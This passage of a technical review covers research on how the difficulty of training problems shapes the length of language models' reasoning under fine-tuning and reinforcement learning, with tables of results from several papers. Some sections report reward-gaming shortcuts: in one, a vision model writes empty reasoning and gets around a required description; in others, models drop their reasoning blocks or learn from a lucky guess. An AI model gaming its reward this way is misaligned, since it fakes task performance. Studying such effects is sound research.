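| Test | Qwen, answers only | Qwen, with reasoning | Llama, answers only | Llama, with reasoning |
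| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban as in training (6 × 6 grid, one box) | 98% | 100% | 92% | 99% |
| 10 × 10 grid, one box | 64% | 53% | 53% | 60% |
| 6 × 6 grid, two boxes | 35% | 57% | 30% | 58% |
| 10 × 10 grid, two boxes | 19% | 28% | 8% | 24% |
| General Points as in training | 61% | 95% | 71% | 96% |
| Some numbers from 14 to 19 | 2% | 80% | 2% | 80% |
| Five cards | 0% | 26% | 1% | 18% |

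In General Points, the answer-only models almost never solved a harder problem. The harder problems use larger numbers but still only four cards, so they need roughly as many steps as the easier ones. The failure therefore looks more like a shortcut that works only for familiar numbers than a chain that stops too early. Lin and colleagues also attribute the results to shortcuts that fit the training data but aren't a general procedure.

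The difference was smaller in Sokoban, and on the larger grid with one box, Qwen did better after training on answers alone. One reason may be that the model plays Sokoban one move at a time and sees the new position after each move. Even a model that answers directly can make up to 30 decisions per puzzle, whereas in General Points it has to produce the whole formula at once.

The answer-only models also kept following a rule from training after the prompt changed it. When the prompt told them to write 1, 2, 3 or 4 instead of "up", "down", "left" or "right", they solved no Sokoban puzzles. When the researchers gave the same instruction but scored the moves by the old words, Qwen solved 93% and Llama 90%. Both had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training.

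Varying the command words during training fixed this, raising success with unfamiliar commands to at least 84%. But when the training answers contained no reasoning, success on the hardest Sokoban puzzles was still only 9% for Qwen and 12% for Llama. Adding reasoning raised it to 40% and 30%, the best result for each model. The models thus needed varied commands to follow unfamiliar instructions, and examples with reasoning to handle harder problems.

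The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the written steps. The reasoning came from a model that had practised the same games, and it gave the student models much more text to learn from. The researchers also reported results from the stage of training with the best average score across the tests, including the harder versions. The answer-only models might have solved more of the hard problems if the researchers had made them reason first, so their low scores may reflect a lost habit of writing out reasoning, like the missing traces after answer-only training on chemistry.

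### Long traces for easy problems

If the length of the reasoning matters more than the difficulty of the problem, easy problems with long solutions should be as useful for training as hard ones. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each example in one training set combined two unrelated easy questions, such as how long 48 blacksmiths need to shoe 60 horses and how many of 25,197,624 hot dogs are left over when they are packed in fours. The other set used single hard problems, such as finding the angle at which a falling ladder starts to slip. The solutions in both sets were about equally long.

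The 32-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% on AIME 2024 after training on either set. In another comparison, the easy set consisted of problems with several sub-questions. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 13.3% after training on these and 10.0% after training on hard problems, a difference of one problem.

This second comparison is weak evidence, and a worse test than the pairs of unrelated questions, because the supposedly easy problems may not have been easy. The prompt used to generate them included instructions to build in a "bottleneck" that would force solvers to think deeply, and to avoid problems that are difficult only because they have more steps.

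Shen and colleagues also varied the length of the traces while keeping problem difficulty constant. They trained the larger model on 300 examples with traces of about 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 tokens. Accuracy on MATH problems rose from 87.6% with the shortest traces to nearly 93% with the longest, and accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 56.9% to over 63%. The set with the longest traces contained about eight times as much text as the one with the shortest, so the amount of training text could explain part of the gain.

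The length of the training traces carried over to the MATH test, but only in part.

| Length of training traces | Average tokens, right answers | Average tokens, wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1,500 | 2,148 | 8,247 |
| About 12,000 | 4,716 | 15,695 |

Training on traces eight times as long roughly doubled the length of the model's output. The model trained on short traces gave wrong answers that were more than five times as long as those traces. In those answers, "but" and "wait" made up almost 9% of the words, compared with about 2% in the wrong answers of the model trained on long traces. The short-trace model seems to have switched approaches repeatedly, which is closer to dropping approaches too early than to reasoning too briefly.

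The difficulty of the training problems may still matter for the hardest test problems. Shen and colleagues built a set of 1,000 examples, 800 of which joined two mathematics problems and their solutions to reach about 32,000 tokens. The model they trained on it scored 95.6% on MATH, higher than the models they compared it with. But it scored 50.7% on AIME 2024, where two models trained on similarly small sets of carefully selected problems scored 57.1% and 64.7%.

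### Short chains after complete solutions

A model trained on complete solutions to easy problems can still reason too briefly on harder ones. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) on step-by-step solutions to three kinds of problem: adding numbers digit by digit, following a series of turns to find the final direction, and solving equations written in unfamiliar symbols.

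Both models solved more than 99% of new problems that were as easy as the training ones. The table shows the average number of steps they wrote on much harder problems, with accuracy in brackets.

| Task | Training problems | Hard test problems | Fewest steps needed | Llama 2 | Phi-3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | Up to 3 digits | 4 to 7 digits | 4 | 3.7 (0.0%) | 5.4 (5.4%) |
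| Turns | Up to 10 turns | 21 to 30 turns | 21 | 19.4 (42.0%) | 24.9 (62.7%) |
| Equations | Up to 5 steps | At least 9 steps | 9 | 11.6 (7.9%) | 10.0 (4.1%) |

On addition and turns, Llama 2 wrote fewer steps on average than even the shortest hard problem requires. Liu and colleagues also observed on the equations that a model trained only on complete solutions to easy problems tended to skip steps on harder ones, which lowered its accuracy. Missing steps in the data can't explain this, because every training solution was complete.

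However, short chains don't explain all the errors. Phi-3-mini wrote longer chains than Llama 2 on addition and still got almost 95% of the hard problems wrong. The models may have been unable to carry out some steps on longer inputs, as well as tending to write too few.

The researchers then taught the models to skip steps. They first trained a model to solve a problem in the number of steps the prompt specified. They then asked it to solve the training problems in one or two fewer steps than usual, and added the correct shortened solutions to the complete ones for the next round of training. For addition and turns, they usually had to supply some shortened solutions at the start, because the models did not produce them on their own. After five rounds, they trained a new model on both the complete and shortened solutions, without specifying a number of steps.

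Fine-tuning on easy problems raised accuracy on hard problems in most cases. Llama 2 improved from 42.0% to 51.8% on turns and from 0.0% to 4.8% on addition, but stayed at about 8% on equations. Its already short chains for addition fell from 3.7 to 2.1 steps because it now added several digits in a single step. In the formula for the best chain length, this corresponds to a higher ability per step, which makes the best chain shorter.

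A comparison using Phi-3-mini on equations shows what each kind of solution contributed.

| Training solutions | Accuracy, somewhat harder equations | Accuracy, hardest equations | Steps, hardest equations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete only | 98.0% | 4.1% | 10.0 |
| Shortened only | 93.7% | 7.9% | 7.4 |
| Both | 99.0% | 11.1% | 8.0 |

The mixture did best on both sets. In a separate run, training for longer on complete solutions alone lowered accuracy on the hardest equations, so extra training does not explain the gain. But even the best model failed on almost nine in ten of these equations, and accuracy on hard problems often varied by several points between runs.

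Skipping steps on some tasks did not make Phi-3-mini skip them on others. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained it on data that included shortened solutions for two tasks but only complete ones for the third. On the third task, it used about the same average number of steps as a model trained on complete solutions for all three. On the hardest turn problems, for example, the averages were 24.9 and 25.0. Because the training data included complete solutions for the third task, the experiment does not show whether the model would skip steps on a task without them.

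### How far reasoning extends beyond training

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how far beyond its training a model can reason, using logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives facts, rules such as "every cat is a mammal", and four possible conclusions, only one of which follows. A puzzle's depth is the number of levels of reasoning in the proof. The researchers used reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning, to train Qwen3-4B on puzzles of every depth up to a maximum, and then tested it on deeper ones.

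Models trained to greater depths could solve deeper puzzles. But for the two models trained to the greatest depths, 12 and 14, accuracy approached chance (25% with four options) at about three times the training depth, or around 36 and 42 levels.

A constant risk of error per level would produce a gentler decline. If a model solved 90% of puzzles at depth 12, it would still solve 0.9³, or 73%, at depth 36. However, many rules have several conditions that each need their own proof, so a proof three times as deep can contain far more than three times as many steps. The result shows a limit on how far the training extends, but the models may have failed for reasons other than writing too little.

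Easy puzzles were a help in reaching greater depths. The number of training updates T that a model needed for 90% accuracy grew with the maximum depth D according to a power law:

T ∝ D^γ

For puzzles whose rules use only "if" and "and", γ was 1.33 when the depth increased gradually during training, 1.70 when all depths were mixed, and 2.36 when every puzzle had the maximum depth. Doubling the depth therefore multiplied the number of updates by about 2.5, 3.2 and 5.1 respectively.

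Training on simple puzzles also did not make the model worse at other difficult tasks. Its average accuracy on eight sets of mathematics, science and general reasoning problems was 49.4% before training. Accuracy levelled off at around 52% when the training puzzles used the simplest logic and reached about 60% when they used the richest.

Harder problems usually need longer chains, so it is difficult to tell whether a model fails because the problem is unfamiliar or because the chain is too long. Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, used a task that separates these two causes. They trained models with about a million parameters on strings of 32 nested bracket pairs. The models had to list the opening brackets that lead to the most deeply nested pair.

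The researchers trained some models on bare answers and others on traces that remove one unneeded pair at a time until only the path to the deepest pair is left. If that path contains d pairs, a full trace has 32 − d removals, so strings with shallow nesting need the longest traces. The researchers left some depths out of the training data and tested the models on those.

| Depths left out of training | Traces needed in the test | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, with traces |
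| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle | Within the range of training | 80.5% | 98.0% |
| High | Shorter than in training | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Low | Longer than in training | 39.6% | 21.6% |

Training on traces helped at unfamiliar depths when the test problems needed traces no longer than those in the training data. When they needed longer ones, the models trained on traces did worse than those that answered directly. On a second bracket task, traces again helped at middle and high depths but not at low depths, where the scores were 43.9% without traces and 41.0% with them.

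The content of the traces also mattered. When randomly chosen depths were held out, replacing each trace with dots reduced accuracy from 95.4% to 9.8%, so the extra tokens alone did not help. Leaving out a random 15% of the steps during training raised accuracy on the high depths from 54.7% to 66.7%. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that a mixture of complete and shortened solutions can work better than complete ones alone.

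These findings may not apply to large language models, because the models tested were tiny and trained only on bracket examples. Their results also depended heavily on the random starting weights, so Valle and Reid averaged ten runs. Hase and colleagues attribute the success of easy examples in their own experiments to how much Llama 2 had learned in pretraining. A large model's pretraining data already includes many long solutions, so it may be able to extend a chain of reasoning that a tiny model can't.

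### Harder problems and unfamiliar forms

A target task can differ from the source task in form as well as difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of change using planning problems. The model has to work out the shortest time in which someone could finish a job if independent steps can happen at the same time.

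In one problem about mowing a lawn, a 5-minute step is followed by two steps, of 5 and 15 minutes, that can happen in parallel. Once both are done, a 5-minute step and then a 60-minute step follow. The answer is the length of the longest path, 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes. A model that follows only the other path gets 75, and one that adds up all the steps gets 90.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 802 of the easier problems and tested them on harder ones. Accuracy on the harder problems improved after reinforcement learning, after training on a stronger model's reasoning, and after training on the model's own correct solutions, but not after training on answers alone. As in General Points, training on easy problems helped with harder ones when the model also learned to reason about them.

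Models had much more trouble with a change in the form of the problems. Lin and colleagues also trained models on the same problems expressed as graphs or computer code and tested them on the versions in ordinary language. This training generally helped only a little and sometimes made performance worse, even though the problems required the same procedure.

After training on graphs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered a problem in ordinary language by adding up all the times. Both tasks required finding the longest path, so the model was not misapplying a rule from the graph task. It apparently failed to recognise the same kind of problem in words and used a simpler method instead. An oversimplified answer therefore does not prove that the training problems were too simple.

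## Reinforcement learning experiments: how problem difficulty sets the length of reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model has no solutions to copy, so it can't pick up short answers from its training data. But a problem's difficulty affects whether the model's short or long attempts earn the reward.

### The group-relative update

Most of the experiments in this section use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model samples a group of solutions, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO then works out an advantage for each solution:

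advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those in solutions with a negative advantage less probable. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, show that if k of N solutions are correct, the advantage is √((N − k)/k) for a correct solution and −√(k/(N − k)) for a wrong one. For a group of eight, this gives:

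| Correct solutions | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

If the model always or never solves a problem, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it. In every other group, the positive and negative advantages cancel out. With six correct solutions, for example, the positive advantages add up to 3.46 and the negative ones to −3.46.

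The effect on length depends on whether the correct or the wrong solutions are longer. Suppose the six correct solutions average 2,000 tokens and the two wrong ones average 6,000, so each kind totals 12,000 tokens. Without an adjustment for length, the push against each token in a wrong solution (1.73) is three times as strong as the push towards each token in a correct one (0.58), so responses get shorter. *Cliff* (2026) shows that this kind of update favours longer responses only when the correct solutions in a group are longer than the wrong ones. On a moderately easy problem, a short solution is usually enough, and the failures are often long attempts that went wrong or hit the token limit.

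Correct solutions tend to be shorter. Fatemi and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,204 tokens in its correct answers to MATH problems and 10,436 in its wrong ones. But these averages mix easy and hard problems, and models write more and fail more often on hard ones, so the gap between correct and wrong answers to the same problem is probably smaller.

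Standard GRPO also divides each solution's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that, per token, this rewards short correct solutions more than long ones and penalizes long wrong solutions less than short ones. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), responses therefore get shorter when accuracy is high and longer when it is low, although the effect is small in GRPO because correct and wrong solutions roughly balance.

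Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer solution also has more tokens to add up, so the division alone doesn't determine the effect on length. They reach a similar conclusion by considering the token that ends each response. Reinforcing a correct solution makes the model more likely to stop at that point, and penalising a wrong one makes it more likely to continue.

Observations from training fit this account. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes how training on hard questions favours longer responses until the model solves most of them. In *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model's responses lengthened sharply late in training, after a filter had removed too many of the easier problems.

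### Easy problems and shorter solutions to hard ones

Developers often leave easy problems out of reinforcement learning because a group of sampled answers with no failures gives no training signal. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shorter but not Worse* that this makes reasoning needlessly long, and that including moderately easy problems would keep it shorter.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking in two stages. The first used mathematics problems with a deliberately high share of moderately easy ones, though they don't say how high. They removed problems that the model solved in all 16 attempts but kept those it never solved. The second, much shorter stage used 14,500 harder problems. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the average response length in tokens.

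| Test | Before training | After the easier stage | After the harder stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 73.3% (21,090) | 60.0% (10,604) | 70.0% (9,368) |
| Hardest olympiad problems | 4.6% (29,642) | 35.8% (12,380) | 47.4% (11,612) |
| Graduate-level science | 67.2% (8,882) | 63.6% (6,926) | 70.2% (6,290) |
| MATH | 97.6% (5,466) | 95.0% (3,575) | 95.2% (3,162) |
| Grade-school problems, reworded | 89.1% (1,792) | 89.2% (2,124) | 89.0% (1,893) |

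By the end of training, the model wrote less than half as much on AIME and solved only one fewer of the 30 problems. This is the clearest case in which training with many easy problems shortened reasoning on hard ones with almost no loss of accuracy. But after the easier stage alone, the model solved four fewer AIME problems than before, and it made up three of those only after training on harder problems. Some of this drop and recovery may be chance, since the model scored about 70% on AIME in checks at the end of the easier stage, even with a lower token limit than in the final test.

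A weaker model with 3 billion parameters scored 35.3% on the olympiad problems, so the original Qwen model's 4.6% probably reflects trouble finishing its answers or having them graded, not a lack of mathematical ability. The large gain after training therefore probably overstates how much the model's mathematical ability improved. Average accuracy on the other five tests, including one on following instructions, barely changed with training, going from 73.1% to 72.8%.

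The easy problems may not have caused the shortening. Responses during training were limited to about 16,000 tokens, and at first more than 15% of them reached this limit. Those responses could not earn a reward, regardless of the problem's difficulty, so the limit alone would favour shorter reasoning. Bounhar and colleagues did not train a second copy of the model on only hard problems with the same limit, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

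To vary difficulty, Fatemi and colleagues chose three sets of four AIME 2024 problems, which the model solved in 37.5%, 25% and 16% of attempts on average, and trained it on each set separately. Responses became shorter as accuracy rose on all three sets, even the hardest, so occasional success may be enough to favour shorter responses.

They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. For this they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares the reward with a second network's estimate instead of with the rest of a group, so the model gets a signal even when every attempt fails. The average loss for a response of T tokens is roughly

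loss ≈ −R / ((1 − λ)T)

where R is the reward minus the estimate and λ is a setting, usually 0.95. For a wrong answer with R = −0.5, the loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens but only 0.001 at 10,000. Training reduces the loss, so it favours long wrong answers. For a correct answer, the sign flips and short responses do best. In the experiment, the loss fell as the responses grew.

Under GRPO, by contrast, responses to four unsolvable olympiad problems quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Every advantage was zero, so only the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour, influenced training. Responses probably shrank because shorter ones incur less of this penalty. Extremely hard problems can therefore produce very long or very short responses, depending on the algorithm.

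In the main experiment, Fatemi and colleagues trained two reasoning models with PPO on just eight problems from the hardest level of MATH. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses shrank from 10,510 to 6,632 tokens, while its accuracy fell from 53.3% to 51.7%. The training also shortened responses to science questions. The smaller model's responses shrank from 2,597 to 821 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 40.6% to 53.1%.

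Both models' accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 3.2 points on all three mathematics tests, although the paper describes accuracy as preserved or improved. The average rose only because of the science questions. The researchers chose which stage of training to report partly by how short the responses were, so other stages might have had higher accuracy with longer reasoning.

### Hard problems and longer answers to easy ones

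Hard problems also affect the length of answers to easy ones. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a model solved on every attempt at the start of training. Such problems give GRPO no signal, yet the model's answers to them grew longer during training. Its answers to test problems, which it never trained on, also grew longer, so the lengthening must have carried over from other problems.

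To find out what the longer reasoning contained, the researchers counted words that signal hesitation or checking, such as "however" and "wait". These words became more common on both easy and hard test problems, but increased more on the hard ones. They can start a useful search for another approach when a problem is hard, but on easy problems they mostly lead to reasoning the model doesn't need.

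A general tendency toward longer or shorter reasoning, shared across easy and hard problems, would explain both effects. The same weights produce the answers to both kinds of problem, so training that makes "wait" more probable at a difficult point also makes it more probable where nothing is in doubt. Similarly, a model that learns to stop sooner on moderately easy problems may also stop sooner on hard ones.

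The response length a model learns in training carries over only partly from one kind of problem to another, because models still adjust to each problem. After the easier stage in the experiment by Bounhar and colleagues, responses to AIME problems were half as long, but responses to the reworded grade-school problems were 19% longer.

Wu, Chen and colleagues then tried to shorten only the unnecessary reasoning. Their method, dynamic outlier truncation, applies to groups in which all 32 solutions are correct. It cuts off any solution more than three standard deviations longer than the average, and a solution that loses its answer this way counts as wrong. If this happens to one of the 32, its advantage is −5.57 and the others get 0.18 each. A group that would otherwise give no training signal therefore discourages excess length.

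With the full training method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to AIME 2024 problems shrank from 15,498 to 5,151 tokens, while accuracy rose from 30.0% to 52.2%. The same training without cutting any responses still reduced their length to 6,879 tokens and reached 51.5% accuracy. The cuts therefore account for only about a sixth of the reduction, and much of the rest may come from the 8,000-token limit on responses during training. The researchers, however, emphasise that cutting fewer than 0.5% of responses was enough to shorten reasoning overall.

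The training problems were all mathematical, but the model's reasoning also became shorter in programming. On a set of competition programming problems, its responses shortened from 13,706 to 6,903 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 16.4% to 22.6%.

### When the reward itself limits length

Hard problems can have the opposite effect when the reward also depends on length. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) let a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model write up to 16,000 tokens but rewarded a correct answer only if the response stayed within 4,000. They put the training problems that the model solved in more than half of eight attempts into an easier set and the rest into a harder set.

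Training on the harder set alone made the model's responses very short. The model stopped double-checking its work, and its accuracy dropped on several mathematics tests. Training on the easier set was stable and preserved the model's ability to solve hard problems, with accuracy on AIME 2025 about the same as or slightly higher than after training on all the problems.

The group-relative update helps explain why. In a group of eight responses, a single success has an advantage of 2.65, while each success in a group with seven successes has an advantage of 0.38. Under this reward, the single success is always short, while many of the failures are long. A model can therefore learn to produce short responses before it learns to solve the problems.

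Wu, Xu and colleagues call this the "short is correct" trap, and they also produced it with easier problems. In one run, they ignored all wrong answers, so the model learned only from correct responses, and only the short ones earned a reward. After about 400 updates, the length of its responses collapsed and it stopped reasoning. Limiting the responses themselves to 4,000 tokens worked much better. This made the wrong responses shorter too, so length separated success from failure less clearly.

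The researchers applied the improved method to seven Qwen3 models, using only the easier problems. The reasoning version of the 30-billion-parameter model wrote 15% less on AIME 2025, and its accuracy rose from 84.2% to 86.3%. On private tests covering ten other domains, which the researchers don't name, its responses were 13% shorter on average, and accuracy fell from 30.7% to 30.0%. The model's responses thus became shorter outside mathematics too, with little loss of accuracy.

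### Shortcuts in questions about images

Easy questions may do more harm when a model has to read an image before it can reason. In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 272,600 questions about charts, diagrams, documents and photographs. The reward depended on the answer and on whether the model wrote its reasoning first, but not on what the reasoning contained.

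The model learned to write short traces that contained little reasoning. One test question showed a chart of shipment sizes and asked how many shipments had exactly 56 boxes. The model wrote only that it needed to look for the number 56 in the plot, then answered 1, when the correct answer was 0. Xia and colleagues argue that such traces were good enough for easy training questions and that the model then used them on harder ones.

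To prevent this, they made the model describe the image in detail before reasoning. The model also earned a small extra reward if its language component could answer the question from the description alone. On the shipment question, the new model listed all the values in the chart, found no 56 among them and answered 0. The table shows accuracy on four sets of visual questions.

| Model | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
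| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 61.5% | 19.1% | 52.4% | 82.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 61.8% | 20.3% | 54.3% | 78.6% |
| GRPO with descriptions | 69.4% | 24.7% | 66.5% | 84.1% |

Ordinary GRPO lowered accuracy on only one set, so the main harm from the shortcut was that the model improved much less than it could have. In a smaller experiment with training on charts alone, GRPO lowered accuracy on both mathematical sets, including a drop from 61.5% to 59.0% on MathVista. Requiring a description raised the MathVista score to 62.6%, and also rewarding the description raised it to 64.6%.

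These experiments do not isolate the effect of easy questions, because Xia and colleagues did not sort the training questions by difficulty or train a model on hard ones alone. The shortcut could also come from a reward that accepts empty reasoning. The remedy may work mainly because it makes the model extract more information from the image, which would help on questions of any difficulty.

With a weak, constant KL penalty, the model bypassed the remedy by putting a short piece of reasoning where the description belonged and leaving the reasoning block empty. Starting with a stronger penalty and gradually reducing it prevented this.

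### A reward that accepts direct answers

A model can also stop producing a reasoning block when the reward makes the block optional. *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance* (Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards in six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The strict reward required a reasoning block followed by an answer block. The flexible reward also accepted an answer block alone, or several alternating reasoning and answer blocks.

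Every run with the flexible reward ended with the model writing only an answer block, whatever the task or training algorithm. The researchers had expected the models to reason on hard problems and skip the reasoning on easy ones. Accuracy was lower than with the strict reward in 21 of 24 comparisons across mathematics, programming, logic and planning. The average drop over all 24 was 3.6 points. The largest loss on GSM8K was in Gemma 3 12B, which scored 94.6% with the strict reward and 86.4% with the flexible one. Gemma 3 4B did slightly better with the flexible reward, scoring 73.1% compared with 72.4%.

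These losses are surprisingly small for models that answer directly. Qwen2.5 7B solved 85.5% of GSM8K problems here after it had dropped its reasoning block, whereas models with about 70 billion parameters solved fewer than half when Tang and colleagues asked for only the final answer. The flexible reward allowed any text inside the answer block, so the models probably still wrote some of their reasoning there, though with fewer steps.

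In further tests, three mutually exclusive formats earned the same reward, and every run settled on the simplest, a bare final answer in a box. When the formats were nested and the most complex earned four times as much as the simplest, the models still learned the simplest first, but then learned the others. A large enough incentive can therefore at least partly overcome the preference for simple formats.

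The strength of the KL penalty also affected response length. With a weak penalty, the model learned the short format and received more reward, while a penalty three times as strong kept it closer to its original behaviour and its responses longer. Problem difficulty played no role in this comparison, so skipped reasoning can come from the design of the reward alone, even when the training problems benefit from written steps.

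### When shorter reasoning costs accuracy

How far a model can safely shorten its reasoning depends on the target task. Wu, Chen and colleagues trained models of three sizes with limits of 8,000 and 4,000 tokens per response. The table shows their accuracy on AIME 2024, with the average number of tokens per response in brackets.

| Model size | Before training | 8,000-token limit | 4,000-token limit |
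| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 30.0% (15,498) | 52.2% (5,151) | 43.1% (3,342) |
| 7 billion | 55.1% (13,088) | 62.6% (4,903) | 54.8% (2,958) |
| 32 billion | 72.4% (10,299) | 73.2% (4,151) | 65.3% (2,622) |

With the higher limit, the largest model wrote 60% less and lost no accuracy, so most of what it left out was unnecessary. With the lower limit, it lost 7.1 points on AIME 2024 and 1.5 on an easier competition, but gained 0.2 on MATH, where its responses averaged 861 tokens. We would expect simplified thinking to have a similar effect, making responses long enough for MATH but too short for AIME, although here the cause was a token limit and not easy training problems.

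Accuracy also depends on which solutions the training shortens. When Wu, Chen and colleagues cut unusually long solutions in every group, not just in groups with no failures, the smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 52.2% to 47.8%. Its responses were about as long as before, at 5,071 tokens. Evidently, the model benefited from keeping the long solutions to problems it sometimes failed.

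Average accuracy can hide part of the loss from shortening a model's reasoning. After Wu, Xu and colleagues shortened the reasoning of the non-thinking 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it still answered correctly in 60.8% of attempts on AIME 2025, but the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 83.3% to 76.7%, a drop of two problems. This share fell in three of the seven models, rose in two and stayed the same in two.

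The token limit in a test can change whether training appears to raise or lower accuracy. On AIME 2025, the easier stage of training by Bounhar and colleagues raised accuracy from about 33% to 70% when responses were limited to 16,000 tokens, but lowered it from 73.3% to 60.0% when the limit was 42,000. The original model often needed more than 16,000 tokens to finish. Shorter reasoning clearly helps users who have to limit response length, but only a test that leaves enough tokens for the longer responses can show whether the model has become worse at hard problems.

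## Measurements inside the model

Response lengths and accuracy show that training has changed a model's behaviour, but not which parts of the network changed. To find out, researchers use three main tools to examine the model's weights and its activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes a token.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the words that activate it most.

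A gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in each weight. Its size in each layer shows how strongly a training example pushes that layer's weights to change.

Researchers can edit one component of the model, for instance by switching it off or adding a fixed vector to its activations, and run the model again. If the output changes, the component has a causal effect on it. Tracking features or gradients shows only what correlates with a change in behaviour.

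### Training on one problem at a time

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines what easy problems do to a model during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt each MATH training problem eight times. They called a problem easy if every attempt succeeded, hard if every attempt failed, and medium otherwise. They chose ten problems of each kind and used GRPO to train a separate copy of the model on each problem.

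Each of the 24,576 features tracked in one layer received a reasoning score, which is high if the feature is active mainly on words typical of reasoning. The correlations in the table are apparently between this score and the training step, so a value near +1 means the score rose steadily.

| Words on which the feature is active | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
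| "=", as in "4 · 2 = 8" | rose | fell | −0.77 |
| "There", as in "There are 9 such numbers" | rose | fell | −0.91 |
| "Multiplying", "substituting" | rose slightly | +0.79 | −0.24 |
| "we", "find", "solving" | rose slightly | +0.81 | −0.67 |
| "Therefore", "so", "they" | −0.59 | −0.47 | +0.83 |
| "is" | −0.53 | −0.57 | +0.44 |

Training on easy problems strengthened features for short reasoning that immediately reaches a result, while medium problems strengthened those for carrying out operations. Hard problems strengthened features for connective filler, which appears in long explanations, valid or not. The researchers conclude that easy problems mainly reward a model for quickly reducing a calculation to its final value, which is how one would expect simplified thinking to begin.

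But the model did not do worse on harder problems when its features for short reasoning became stronger. It scored 64.0% on 500 MATH test problems before training, and the table shows its accuracy afterwards.

| Training problem | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 66.3% | 65.0% | 68.6% |
| Medium | 67.3% | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| Hard | 63.5% | 48.0% | 71.4% |

All ten easy problems raised accuracy on MATH, and none lowered it on a set of olympiad problems. The easy and medium groups also differed little in difficulty, since at the start of training the model solved the easy problems in about 81% of attempts and the medium ones in 73%. The contrast between their features may therefore be due as much to the particular problems as to their difficulty.

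The clearest case of skipped reasoning came from a hard geometry question, on which the model sometimes wrote only the number 40, which happened to be correct and earned the reward. Over 58 updates on this question, its average response shrank from 510.7 to 45.7 tokens, mostly within the first 20 updates. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH and from 30.7% to 21.9% on the olympiad problems. GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage, so a single lucky guess can strongly influence the model. The filler features can't explain this run, because the researchers associate them with longer responses.

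The researchers also trained models on whole sets of easy, medium or hard problems, and the features that emerged fit the account less well. Five features emerged only with easy problems, and the one they could clearly interpret promotes words used in formal proofs, such as "Lemma" and "claim". Another 35 emerged only with hard problems. Some of these promote "implies" and "assume", which are not filler, and the researchers regard many of the others as probable statistical artefacts.

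All these feature results are correlations, because the researchers tracked the features without editing them. In a more direct test, they used reasoning features to weight the training updates and to rank solutions when a whole group had the same reward. This method averaged 38.4% accuracy on five mathematics tests, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training on all the problems. But the paper elsewhere reports 37.6% for what seems to be the same ordinary training, which would reduce the gain from 1.7 percentage points to 0.8.

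### Larger gradients from bare answers

*What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking* (2024) suggests why training on bare answers might disturb a model more than training on worked solutions. Li, Li and Zhou computed gradients for ten models, without training any of them, on the same questions paired with only the answer, a brief explanation, or a detailed explanation written by GPT-4o.

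They measured the size of each layer's gradient by its nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the gradient matrix. They then averaged the difference in this norm between each layer and the next. The table gives the results for one group of attention weights in Qwen2-1.5B.

| Questions | Answer only | Brief explanation | Detailed explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra word problems | 17.32 | 2.36 | 0.64 |
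| Common sense | 27.40 | 4.01 | 0.82 |

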